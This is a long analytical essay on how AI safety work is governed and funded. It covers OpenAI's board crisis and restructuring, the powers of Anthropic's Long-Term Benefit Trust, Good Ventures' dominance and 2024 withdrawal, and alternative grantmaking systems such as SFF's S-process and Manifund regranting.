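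The way the directors dismissed Altman is much harder to defend. The reviewers found that the board had the authority to dismiss him but that his conduct did not require it, and criticised the directors for acting without a full inquiry or giving him a chance to respond. The directors did not secure the support of senior staff beforehand. They also did not tell employees what Altman had done, so others supplied the explanation, and the argument soon became one about effective altruism. The movement's wider record is relevant here because McCauley had just been through a crisis at EV, where trustees also had great formal responsibility and little professional support. But Sutskever and D'Angelo took part in the same mistakes, and D'Angelo had years of experience running companies.

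Even a well-prepared board might have lost. OpenAI's value lay largely in employees who were free to leave and in computing power that Microsoft supplied. Microsoft's commitment was more than 400 times as large as the grant that had bought Karnofsky's seat. The non-profit could have kept legal control while most of the people who made OpenAI valuable moved to a competitor. The directors might have changed the outcome by persuading a few hundred employees of the case against Altman, but they had no legal means of making anyone stay.

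In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26% of it and can appoint and remove every director. An agreement with California's attorney general lets the foundation's Safety and Security Committee stop the release of a model. Ordinarily, though, Altman or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that the settlement was stronger than earlier proposals. But she worried that many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, where it is "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

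Christiano joined the foundation's board and its safety committee in September 2026, and he is a non-voting observer on the company's board. He wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that people might irreversibly lose control of AI in the very near term and that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to make that risk acceptable. OpenAI again has a director from the movement's early AI safety circle, and this time the safety committee has explicit authority over releases.

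### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, but it has no non-profit parent. Instead, a body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a special Class T share that pays nothing and lets the Trust elect and remove some of the directors. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the Trust's power was to grow as the company got older and raised more money. The Trust is meant to have five trustees with no financial interest in the company, who serve one-year terms and elect their successors. Anthropic's founders helped choose the first five, all of whom had some connection to effective altruism or its funders.

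| First trustees | Connection | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Neil Buddy Shah | Former managing director at GiveWell | Chair |
| Kanika Bahl | Runs Evidence Action, a charity GiveWell has long supported | Left |
| Zach Robinson | Headed EV's American charity and later the Centre for Effective Altruism | Left |
| Paul Christiano | Former adviser to Open Philanthropy | Left by May 2024 |
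| Jason Matheny | Runs the RAND Corporation, a research group with Open Philanthropy funding | Left by May 2024 |

By October 2026, the other trustees were Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke and the astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs, according to *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026). One seat was empty because Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California judge, had left in August to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. Nothing suggests that he was lenient with the company as a trustee, but the rule against financial interests does little to protect trustees' independence if they can later take jobs at Anthropic.

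These changes made the Trust less dependent on the movement but left it with less expertise. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a critical forum post, pointed out in 2024 that Christiano and Matheny had been the Trust's two AI safety experts and that nobody had replaced them. Few potential trustees both understand the risk of losing control of AI and have never worked for or taken money from the movement's institutions.

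### What the Trust can do

According to the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* that Anthropic filed in October 2026 to list its shares, the Trust elects and removes a majority of the directors (four of seven). The seven co-founders jointly hold another special share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other three directors. Buyers of ordinary shares therefore cannot outvote the founders or choose most of the board.

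According to Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026), the filing explicitly rules out any authority for the trustees over daily management or strategy. They can give advice and replace directors who ignore it. The legal scholar Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement for executives to defer to the board on whether to release a dangerous model. Press reports that the Trust can block major decisions, such as Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), are right only in the sense that the directors it appoints could outvote the others.

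In 2026, the directors chosen by Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust lost their board majority for several months. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) found that one of the Trust's four directors had resigned in May and that the seat was still empty on 7 October. That left three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by shareholders, including Dario and Daniela Amodei. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, breaks ties unless he has a conflict of interest. On most questions, management could therefore have prevailed even if the Trust's directors all voted together, while the company was preparing the largest stock market listing in history. The Trust could have restored the majority by filling the seat.

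### Can it restrain the company?

Much of the dispute is about who can override the Trust. Its designers let shareholders change its rules without the trustees' consent if a large enough majority agreed, and the required majority was to rise as the Trust gained power (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023)). They reasonably worried that five people who choose their own successors could also go wrong. But critics could not judge how easy an override would be without knowing the required majority and who could vote. Amazon and Google, two of the largest investors, hold no voting shares, so they could not vote on an override.

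The company's charter seems to protect the Trust more strongly. According to *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, another forum analysis, the charter prevents Anthropic from taking away the Trust's powers while the special share exists, and only the Trust can agree to convert that share. The analysis also found that Anthropic must give the Trust five days' notice before a sale or transfer of half the voting power. loops likewise found no override in the charter and inferred that any way of dismantling the Trust must be in the separate trust agreement, which was not public in early October.

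Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, concluded after reading the listing documents that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*). He expected the founders to run the company indefinitely and the Trust to take over only once enough of them had left. He also thought the Trust looked like a good body for corporate governance but not for AI safety.

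If Mowshowitz is right, the alliance that defeated OpenAI's directors would be stronger at Anthropic. Altman and his employees had to threaten to leave, whereas Anthropic's founders and employees could win a dispute with the Trust by voting, and could threaten to leave too. The comparison assumes that the staff would side with management. Many of Anthropic's employees joined because they worried about AI, and some might support trustees who made a good case for delaying a model. But they own shares, which a delay would probably make less valuable.

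The Trust has advantages over OpenAI's old board. It can act without dismissing anyone, by choosing directors who ask harder questions, and it can replace a director without the upheaval of removing a chief executive. Two of its appointees, Novartis chief executive Vas Narasimhan and former White House official Chris Liddell, make up the board's safety and risk committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Neither made his career in AI safety, but both have run or advised large institutions. However, Anthropic has used an exemption for companies with a controlling shareholder to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the board's nominations and governance committee.

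Public benefit law also gives the directors a lot of discretion. Experts told the Associated Press that Anthropic has wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to humanity, and one of them, Sarah Kreps of Cornell, said the real test would come when that benefit "becomes costly" (ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026)). Delaying a model by three months would cost Anthropic revenue and might let a competitor release a similar one first. It could also lower the value of the founders' shares, which they have largely promised to charity, so some of the people best placed to argue for the delay would have both charitable and personal reasons to oppose it.

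## 2023 to 2025: dependence on one donor and its effect on the work

After FTX failed, most large projects in effective altruism and AI safety again relied on Good Ventures. According to one forum estimate, Open Philanthropy granted $691 million in 2023, or 89% of the total, and the movement's other funders granted about $87 million. The estimate excluded donors who gave through GiveWell, because many of them do not consider themselves part of the movement, but included all of Open Philanthropy's grants, including those for global health. Bednet charities could look for money elsewhere more easily than the movement's own institutions.

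### What Good Ventures stopped funding

In June 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would leave "a handful of sub-causes" and would not, by default, expand into new ones. The areas it was leaving made up less than 5% of its yearly grantmaking and less than 10% of any one programme. Its leaders had to spend time and energy on each new area, and rapid growth had stretched them too thin. Good Ventures said that it had made the decision without Open Philanthropy's staff, and that it was probably giving up significant opportunities to do good.

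Neither organisation published a list of the areas. Grantees and other forum members worked out that the areas included the welfare of wild animals, shrimp and insects, and research on whether AI systems could matter morally. Good Ventures also stopped funding efforts to build the rationality community, a network of people interested in clear reasoning that produced much early AI safety work. Separately, Open Philanthropy ended its community-building grants for work with high-school students. Some of the affected groups described their losses in answers to *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift*, a forum question from later that year.

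| Organisation | What it lost | What replaced it |
|---|---|---|
| Shrimp Welfare Project | A funder that supplied 80–90% of its money | The Navigation Fund, to the end of 2026 |
| Wild Animal Initiative | Support for research on wild animals | The Navigation Fund, through 2026 |
| Rethink Priorities | Support for work on insects, shrimp, wild animals and digital minds | The Navigation Fund for insects, through 2026; some short-term money for digital minds |
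| Arthropoda Foundation | Grants to the insect scientists it was set up to support | Other donors, in part |
| Leaf, which runs programmes for teenagers | Access to community-building grants | Nobody at the time |

The Navigation Fund, the foundation of cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, rescued three of these organisations. It became the dominant funder of all three, and its commitments to them ended at about the same time. The Shrimp Welfare Project could not have known in June 2024 that it would fully replace its Good Ventures funding. Because it did, its dependence on Good Ventures, measured by the income it could not replace, was close to zero for a year.

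Good Ventures was giving away roughly $600 million a year through Open Philanthropy, so the areas it left, at up to five percent of that, could have been worth as much as $30 million. That is about a third of what all the movement's other funders gave in 2023. A cut that was small for Good Ventures could take away most of a grantee's budget.

Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the discussion site LessWrong and a venue in Berkeley, lost its funding in two steps. Open Philanthropy's *Lightcone Infrastructure General Support 2023* records $2.96 million over two years, including a $370,000 "exit grant" for everything except LessWrong and exploratory work on new projects. Good Ventures then stopped accepting any recommendations to fund Lightcone. Lightcone had also returned about half of its FTX money and spent an amount equal to another 15% of it on lawyers. It cut its spending from about $8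 million a year to $3 million. In late 2024, with around $200,000 in the bank, it asked the public for donations and raised more than $1.6 million.

### Moskovitz's reasons

Moskovitz spent hours answering questions about the withdrawal on the EA Forum. He said that money was the least scarce thing he gave, and that each area he funded also took energy, attention and political influence, and caused stress. He was already anxious about retaliation for his work in national politics, which he believed in, and was less willing to take on such burdens for causes he doubted. After years of thinking about insect welfare, he was still not convinced that it deserved money that could help chickens, cows or pigs, and he wanted someone who felt strongly about it to take over.

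Moskovitz also felt responsible for what grantees did with his money, and did not want to find out that he had paid to give a platform to someone he loathed. In 2019 he and Tuna supported a group that later backed Chesa Boudin, San Francisco's controversial district attorney. Moskovitz had not voted for Boudin and the grant was for unrelated work, but many people in the city still blamed the couple, and a public clarification helped only a little. He once suggested endowing an independent regranter so that he could truthfully say the decisions were no longer his, but Open Philanthropy's staff persuaded him that critics would hold him responsible anyway.

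At first he agreed with a guess that he cared about his reputation and about "weird" projects that might have other downsides for him. He withdrew his agreement when readers treated these concerns as just public relations. He also wrote that he did not sufficiently trust Open Philanthropy's judgement because he had disagreed with the results of too many grants. The donors had almost never overturned a grant that staff approved, but in 2024 they changed what staff could recommend.

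Moskovitz declined to explain individual decisions because every explanation gave critics something else to attack. Several commenters answered that the secrecy was making people distrust Open Philanthropy. They also pointed out that other donors could fill the gaps only if they knew where the gaps were. Good Ventures could have listed the areas it had abandoned without revealing why it had left them.

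### Habryka's account

Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, gave the most detailed criticism in the podcast episode *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me* (2025), whose title refers to the donors' limited time. He said that Moskovitz became more concerned about his reputation between mid-2023 and early 2024, which restricted what Open Philanthropy could support. According to Habryka, staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions, so a project had to be obviously safe for the donor's reputation. Open Philanthropy declined to send anyone to record its side but supplied a written response, which the hosts read at the end. The hosts and Habryka all regretted that the episode was so one-sided.

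Habryka had lost funding and believes that Open Philanthropy does more harm than good, so his account needs outside support. Moskovitz's comments provide some. He wrote that he could not know all his grantees and had first tried to exclude only particular grants. That failed because his impressions when a grant was made did not predict which ones he would regret, so he excluded whole areas. Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, also said that it would set a higher standard for grants that might take up the donors' limited time. Habryka's claim about bandwidth is therefore well supported. His emphasis on reputation is weaker, and a commenter on *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me* objected that this emphasis left out Moskovitz's sense of responsibility and made him look worse than his own words did.

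They also disagreed about what to call the change. Moskovitz said he was reducing the number of areas he had to deal with. Habryka thought "blacklist" was more accurate, because Lightcone worked on AI safety, which Good Ventures still supported, and was excluded for its methods and associations. Both descriptions fit Lightcone's case. But a group that loses funding because a donor dropped its cause can look for other donors who support that cause, while a group excluded for its associations may find that other donors share the objection.

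Habryka also complained that Open Philanthropy's staff had discouraged two attempts to bring in more funders: the system that the Survival and Flourishing Fund uses to divide money, and a similar one called Lightspeed Grants. He had helped build both, and he said the staff had turned down his request for development costs without asking how much he needed. Another forum member thought it natural for Tallinn, whose money these systems mainly distributed, to pay for them. Habryka agreed that this was not a crazy view. Moskovitz said he was sorry if staff had discouraged the work, because he also wanted more donors. He had felt that others were on the way when FTX appeared, but he no longer did.

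### Five ways a funder shapes the work

A dominant donor affects the work most directly by choosing which projects to fund, and the 2024 withdrawal is a clear case. Its effect on right-of-centre work is more disputed. Habryka claimed that Good Ventures would not support AI policy work even slightly right of centre, and Zach Robinson, by then head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, replied only "This is false." Others pointed to earlier grants to the Niskanen Center, a think tank with libertarian roots, and to a criminal justice programme at the American Conservative Union, though neither was for AI policy. Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's work on AI governance, later said that Good Ventures had decided not to fund some kinds of right-of-centre AI advocacy, but that the excluded area was much smaller than Habryka had claimed.

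Grantees may also change their plans to suit a funder without being asked. Someone who had worked at charities inside and outside effective altruism wrote in 2025 that one organisation had made a major change to its strategy after about three sentences of feedback from a funder. The writer also knew of two leaders who had adopted a funder's view on an important question without fully understanding the argument for it. These anecdotes are anonymous and concern more than one funder, so they cannot show how common such deference is. The head of a health charity that gets less than half of its money from the movement found the anecdotes bizarre. He could hardly think of a time in his 11 years in the field when he would have deferred to a funder who knew less about the work than his team did.

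Evidence that grantees stay silent is harder to find, because people who are afraid to criticise a funder seldom say so. There is no documented case from these years of Open Philanthropy or Good Ventures ending a grant because the grantee had criticised them. Lightcone was a harsh critic and lost its funding, but Good Ventures had other reasons and dropped many groups that had not criticised it. Grantees do keep bad news about themselves and each other from funders, so a funder that pays for most of a field may learn of its problems late. According to the same 2025 post, staff at many animal charities knew that certain people were sexually harassing colleagues, but major funders did not hear of it for several years.

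A funder and its grantees can share blind spots because they know the same people, even if the grantees neither fear the funder nor defer to it. Muehlhauser acknowledged that most people in AI governance, whether or not Open Philanthropy funded them, were left of centre and had mostly left-of-centre contacts. He called work with conservative audiences "especially urgent and neglected". He wrote this around the time Republicans won the presidency and both houses of Congress, when the field most needed conservative contacts. Open Philanthropy did not necessarily cause the gap, since Muehlhauser said he had been looking for right-of-centre projects for years. But there would probably have been more such projects if the field had had several large funders, at least one of them conservative.

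A dominant funder's reputation also affects the whole movement. Open Philanthropy paid for Wytham Abbey, a manor house near Oxford that Effective Ventures bought as a conference centre for about £15 million. The purchase embarrassed the movement because many outsiders saw it as a luxury for people who claimed to be frugal. Berger later said he regretted the grant, and the charity put the house up for sale. In 2024, projects that had attracted little bad press lost funding, partly because the donor had to answer for so many others.

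### What researchers have found about the field

Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton University studied AI safety as an "epistemic community", a network whose members share values and ways of deciding what is true. *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024) traces how ideas from effective altruism and research on existential risk combined in the new field. The researchers examined the field's forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. CITP, the Princeton centre where Ahmed presented the research, describes how members spread through technology companies, universities and policy organisations and so keep their ideas in public debate.

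*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), which proposes a code of conduct for the field, takes two main warnings from Ahmed and her colleagues: that members rely heavily on trust and reputation, and that a small group has a large influence on policy. Both could produce a monoculture, in which everyone makes the same mistakes. The code would require researchers to publish the materials behind their results, so that outsiders can check a claim without knowing or trusting whoever made it. That would help sceptics of any funder, though it takes researchers time and some AI safety results are too dangerous to publish in full.

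Ahmed and her colleagues describe the community in detail, but their method cannot show what effect its main funder had. They chose not to study parallel communities in depth, such as researchers who work on present-day harms from AI, so it is hard to know whether AI safety is more closed than other young fields. Shared jargon and close friendships are common wherever a few hundred people work on a new problem. Prize competitions give a funder the most direct influence of the mechanisms they studied, because the funder can choose the question, the judges and the size of the reward.

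People inside the field have similar worries. For *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), an interviewer asked 17 specialists between March 2023 and February 2024 for their own views on what mistakes the community had made. Some said it had been too insular and had too little independent thought, though 17 people are too few to represent the field, and the interviewer's questions changed along the way. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests the problem arose partly because researchers worried about catastrophic risk built their own institutions outside universities, which let them escape academia's bad habits but perhaps lose some of its strengths. For example, a professor whose proposal fails at one agency can usually try several others.

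### A few large grants or many small ones?

Studies of ordinary science give some evidence on how widely to spread research money. *Concentration or dispersal of research funding?* (Aagaard, Kladakis and Nielsen, 2020) reviews 92 articles, selected from 3,567 screened. Most of the arguments in them favoured smaller grants to more people, and many studies found that results per dollar stayed flat or fell as grants grew. Jeremy Berg, then head of one of the US National Institutes of Health, looked at 2,938 researchers his institute supported. Their median output rose with funding up to about $750,000 a year per laboratory and then stopped rising.

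Some evidence also supports large, long-term grants to a few people. Pierre Azoulay and two other economists compared biologists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute with similarly accomplished biologists on ordinary government grants. The institute gives scientists long, flexible funding and tolerates early failure. Its scientists published about 39% more papers and nearly twice as many in the top 1% by citations. This supports Karnofsky's case for hits-based giving. But the institute could take risks partly because the government was funding thousands of other biologists, so its mistakes did not leave biology without money.

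Another study by Azoulay and colleagues found that after 452 eminent life scientists died in the middle of their careers, their collaborators published less in the field. Outsiders published about 8% more papers, and their papers were unusually likely to be highly cited. The researchers concluded that outsiders had been reluctant to challenge a leading figure. Some leading figures in AI safety have also had a say in who gets funding, which should make challenging them harder still.

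None of these studies measured the effect of getting most of a field's money from one source. The number of donors does not determine how widely money is spread, because a single donor can make a thousand small grants and ten donors can all support the same prominent scientist. The results on laboratory size therefore bear more on how Open Philanthropy should divide its money than on whether it should be the main funder. The study of scientists who died is more relevant, because it shows that a dominant person can hold back good work without forbidding it.

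### The fellows in Washington

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places people with technical expertise in government. According to Politico, Open Philanthropy had effectively created the institute in 2022. Some fellows worked for offices that were helping to write AI legislation. Critics feared that the fellows would shift attention from present harms, such as discrimination, to distant catastrophes, and would favour licensing rules that large companies could afford more easily than small ones. They also noted Open Philanthropy's ties to OpenAI and Anthropic.

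Horizon replied that it was non-partisan, that fellows worked for the offices that hosted them, and that funders had no part in choosing or placing them. Muehlhauser later made a broader defence, saying that his staff spent almost no time promoting particular policies. He said they funded many groups that disagreed with each other and sometimes campaigned for opposite laws, and had funded people who did not think AI posed a catastrophic risk. Some grantees proposed rules that nearly all the leading AI companies opposed, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the funder was protecting those companies.

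These replies answer the charge that Open Philanthropy gave the fellows instructions, but they do less to answer a concern about who gets to advise lawmakers. Congressional offices have small budgets and few technical staff, so an adviser paid by someone else is very attractive to them. If one donor pays for many of those advisers, the donor affects which worries lawmakers hear about, even when every fellow is independent. Two months later, Politico reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and other companies, which already had lobbyists, were also helping to pay for a different group of AI fellows in the Senate.

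In 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, and other opponents of regulation went further, claiming that a few effective altruist billionaires, including Moskovitz, had manufactured the campaign for AI rules. These donors did fund advocacy, and Muehlhauser said openly that he thought leading AI companies needed substantial regulation. But the grants don't prove that lawmakers or voters would have been unconcerned without them. The claim does illustrate a disadvantage of concentrated funding. Opponents would have found it much harder to dismiss the same research as one man's project if twenty unrelated funders had supported it.

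### In defence of a dominant funder

Muehlhauser complained in late 2024 that people read too much into Open Philanthropy's refusals. It turned down the vast majority of proposals, he wrote, and most public guesses about its reasons were wrong. Often his team liked a project but was the wrong funder for it, or had other priorities that quarter. A rough calculation supports him. Suppose a funder rejects 80% of good proposals and 95% of poor ones. A refusal then multiplies the odds that a proposal is good by

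0.80 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 0.84

so a project that seemed 50% likely to be good is still about 46% likely to be good. A donor who drops the project because Open Philanthropy did is throwing away a nearly even chance.

In practice, other donors may well treat a refusal from Open Philanthropy as a judgment on the project's quality. One forum member observed that people in the movement saw Open Philanthropy's money as a sign of high status and belonging. Muehlhauser's explanation would also reassure rejected applicants more if they could find out whether they were turned down because of their project or the donor's preferences.

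He said that his team often found other funders for projects Good Ventures did not want. Open Philanthropy advised more than 20 other philanthropists on catastrophic risks, and over the previous year it had helped move tens of millions of dollars of their money, some of it to groups that Good Ventures had dropped. He said he had millions of dollars available for right-of-centre AI policy but too few promising projects to fund. Habryka doubted this account and estimated that Good Ventures still supplied about 95% of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced. If Good Ventures gave $600 million a year, that would leave about $32 million from everyone else. Open Philanthropy later reported directing more than $100 million from other donors in 2024, which would make Good Ventures' share about 86%. The figures differ partly because Habryka did not want to count money those donors would have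 given anyway.

Replacing a dominant funder with several bodies would also be expensive, because they would repeat the same investigations and need more specialists, who are scarce and have spent years learning their fields. Harmful projects would have more chances of getting money. One forum member recalled that FTX's money had quickly reached projects that made the whole movement look bad.

The forum estimate that gave Open Philanthropy 89% of the movement's funding came with an argument that most large organisations cannot diversify. If nearly all the money comes from one source, the average organisation, weighted by size, must get nearly all its money from that source. A charity with a budget of $300,000 can find other donors without much effect on anyone else. A $10 million organisation that wants half its income from other funders needs $5 million of the $87 million they have, which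 leaves less for other organisations. Without new donors, Open Philanthropy's share could fall to half only if it cut its giving to $87 million, which would shrink the field's total funding from $778 million to $174 million.

This arithmetic is sound for a fixed pool of money, but a reply on the forum pointed out that governments and donors outside the movement also support many of the same causes, so the pool is larger than it looks for global health and some animal work. According to the estimate, members who took well-paid jobs in order to donate might raise $25 million to $50 million a year. That is a small part of the total but enough to keep several critics or watchdogs independent, and those are the organisations for which a second funder matters most. Organisations could also spend less. One that gets half its money from Open Philanthropy would no longer need the grant if it halved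 its costs, though few people are willing to take the pay cuts involved.

### Looking for more funders

On the day of the 2024 withdrawal, Open Philanthropy's Berger called heavy reliance on one funder a structural risk, especially for work on global catastrophes, and apologised to grantees surprised by the withdrawal. *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (Berger, 2025) described a major change of direction after ten years of mainly distributing Good Ventures' money. Good Ventures was close to the rate of spending its founders wanted, so further growth would have to come from other donors.

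In October 2025 Open Philanthropy appealed directly to other donors in *AI safety and security need more funders*. It argued that philanthropists were giving far too little to the problem and that the field would be healthier with more large sources of money. The same month it announced that Good Ventures would again consider funding research on digital minds and a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy work. Even if the reversal was welcome, Rethink Priorities and others had already spent more than a year trying to replace money that might now return, because they had depended on one donor.

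Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving in November 2025 and reorganised its work into 13 funds, each open to any donor. A philanthropist who cares about AI but not about farm animals can now join one fund and use its specialists without adopting Moskovitz and Tuna's other priorities. This could reduce the couple's share of the funding. It does less to spread decision-making, because the same staff would advise the new donors. Spreading decisions would require methods such as regranting.

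FAR.AI, an AI safety research group in Berkeley, shows how far an established organisation could diversify its funding. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists five principal supporters behind the commitments FAR.AI received in 2025: Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a Georgetown University research centre, and a fund backed by an association of leading AI companies. FAR.AI said the mix would help it stay independent and survive changes in funding. It did not publish how much each supporter had promised, so Coefficient Giving may still have supplied most of the money. The fund backed by the association depends on AI companies, and FAR.AI plans to develop ways of checking such companies' safety claims.

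## Ways of dividing funding decisions among more people

When Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving, it invited more donors to rely on the same staff. Several smaller funders have instead given more people a say over the same donors' money. Some critics wanted members of the movement to vote on grants. None of these funders allows that, but dozens of chosen individuals now control budgets or advise on large sums.

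### How the S-process works

The most elaborate system is the S-process of the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), in which the S stands for "simulation". A company called Survival and Flourishing Corp manages it. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *S-Process for making grant recommendations*, the donors agree on four to twelve part-time evaluators for each round, who read the applications and hold a series of meetings. The process has five steps:

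1. Each evaluator draws a curve for each project, showing how much good every further dollar would do. The curve falls to zero at the point where the project needs no more money.
2. The donor draws similar curves for the evaluators, showing how much it is worth to let each of them direct another dollar.
3. An algorithm hands out the money in small amounts. The evaluators take turns, and each turn goes to the project where that evaluator thinks the next dollar would do the most good, given what the project already has.
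4. The evaluators discuss the results, change their curves and run the simulation again.
5. The donor makes final adjustments and remains free to ignore the recommendations.

Suppose a donor has $600,000 and two evaluators, Ana and Ben, who are considering projects P, Q and R. They put these values on each successive $100,000 that a project receives:

| Evaluator | Project P | Project Q | Project R |
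|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10, 8, 6, 4, 2 | 7, 5, 3, 1 | 0 |
| Ben | 8, 7, 6, 5, 4 | 0 | 9, 5, 2 |

The donor trusts Ana more than Ben, and values each successive $100,000 that she directs at 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2, compared with 7, 5, 3 and 1 for him. Four of the six highest values are Ana's and two are Ben's, so she gets $400,000 to direct and he gets $200,000. They then take turns directing money until theirs runs out.

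| Turn | Evaluator | Choice | Next best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana | P (10) | Q (7) |
| 2 | Ben | R (9) | P (7) |
| 3 | Ana | P (8) | Q (7) |
| 4 | Ben | P (6) | R (5) |
| 5 | Ana | Q (7) | P (4) |
| 6 | Ana | Q (5) | P (4) |

P ends up with $300,000, Q with $200,000 and R with $100,000. Ana thinks R is worthless and Ben thinks the same of Q, but both projects get money because one evaluator wanted each of them. If every grant needed both evaluators' approval, only P would be funded. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) says the system deliberately favours projects that at least one evaluator is excited about, so its grants do not represent the group's average opinion.

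Ben could do better by lying. If he pretended that P was worthless, he would spend his second turn on R, and Ana would pay for all of P. P would still get $300,000, but $100,000 would move from Q to R. Mowshowitz, who has been an SFF evaluator four times, acknowledged in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026) that people can game the process to some extent, but thought they could not do so without it being obvious. To notice, though, evaluators have to read each other's curves closely, which takes time.

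The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) also runs a simulated evaluator that uses the average of everyone's curves. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) shows how much the results can differ from those of individual evaluators. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety groups, got a recommendation of $1.607 million, of which $1.561 million came from the three evaluators in one track and nothing came from the average. FAR.AI got $919,000, including $676,000 from the average. A committee would probably have liked FAR.AI, but the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's recommendation depended on individual evaluators who were enthusiastic about it.

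About 28% of the money in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF's) 2025 round was in matching pledges, which SFF pays only if the grantee raises money elsewhere. The pledges were meant partly to make grantees more independent. SFF also reran the round's simulation with a larger budget and published the results in *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round*, so that other donors could see where the next $5 million would have gone.

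### The 2026 round

SFF's main round in 2026 recommended $63.13 million across 115 grants, more than twice its highest estimate of $28 million. A second donor, Moskovitz, provided 46% of the money. This made SFF less dependent on Tallinn but also less of an alternative to Coefficient Giving, whose main donor is Moskovitz.

Twelve evaluators worked in a main track and two smaller tracks, one for work on freedom and one for work on fairness. SFF had expected the freedom track to allocate $2 million to $4 million, but that track's evaluators accounted for $31.22 million, almost half the total. The donors' curves can therefore concentrate decisions again if donors defer mostly to a few of the evaluators they have picked.

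The round went badly in other ways. Ethan Ashkie, who runs Survival and Flourishing Corp, wrote in September that its process had "created confusion and uncertainty", provoked a backlash from some evaluators and delayed decisions. The company also declined to process some grants that evaluators had recommended, because it did not want to support people who spread messages advocating violence, or work that would foreseeably inflame public debate about AI. It consulted a panel of nine outside organisations on 30 to 35 grants, and later said that its earlier communications had wrongly described the panel as able to approve or veto them. Three of the panel's four named members, including FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety, had received SFF recommendations in 2025. Groups that compete for the same money know the field well but have an obvious conflict of interest when judging each other.

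In October, SFF withdrew a recommended grant to the researcher John Wentworth over public statements it found objectionable, according to Manifund. An enthusiastic evaluator can get a project recommended, but the donors and the company that runs the process can still reject it.

One of the 2026 evaluators criticised the process in *SFF is very suboptimal*. SFF had told evaluators to expect 30 hours of work, which is nine minutes per application if spread evenly over the roughly 200 applications. A grant investigator at Coefficient Giving typically spends one to three months on a case. The evaluator read no application in full. The curves also caused mistakes. An experienced colleague drew curves implying that no applicant could use more than $1.7 million, and changed some of them after the evaluator objected. Applicants waited five months for a decision. Survival and Flourishing Corp replied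 that evaluators had to form opinions on only 50 proposals and had divided the deeper investigations among themselves. It also found that its software had cut short three of the evaluator's notes and reverted a fourth.

Even this critic thought the round probably achieved more than half of what a better system could have with the same budget, and liked that it kept power with the donors instead of giving it to a permanent staff. Mowshowitz agreed with the specific complaints but still took a positive view overall. He said the process was "clearly breaking down" under the number of applications. Adding evaluators would not fix that if each still had to review every application.

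### Giving individuals their own budgets

SFF's Speculation Grants let projects get funding without waiting for the main round. About 40 people each have a budget of roughly $400,000 to $500,000 and can approve a grant alone. SFF then deducts the grant from whatever the next round recommends for the same project. As a check on these grantmakers, SFF later adjusts their budgets through what it calls "impact futures" (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2025). In April and May 2026, the grantmakers approved more than $8 million, months before SFF announced anything from the main round.

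The 2025 results give some idea of how well the two methods agree. Of the money individuals had already paid out, $6.15 million was within the round's recommendations and $0.59 million exceeded them. The Center for AI Safety, for example, had received $433,911 from individuals, but its recommended amount was $289,000. These figures are weaker evidence of agreement than they appear, because applicants usually need a Speculation Grant to enter the round, so the evaluators mostly see projects that at least one person has already backed.

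Manifund, founded in 2023, uses regranting, which the FTX Future Fund had tried on a larger scale. Its regrantors decide on grants independently, sometimes within days. The main check on them is that Manifund publishes proposals and grants on its website. Donors can pay for a project directly or add to a regrantor's budget. About $7 million went to some 167 projects in the first ten months of 2026. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, a multi-donor fund, made $2.77 million of grants through Manifund in the same period, so an open platform can still get a large part of its money from one source.

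A related site, grantmaking.ai, ran a $1 million round in 2026 with money from one donor, Anton Makiievskyi, and funded 33 of 581 applications. According to *$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai*, the round set aside $100,000 as regranting budgets for the people who wrote the best comments on applications. This is a cheap way to find good judges whom the organisers don't already know, whereas most regrantors get their budgets because a funder knows and trusts them.

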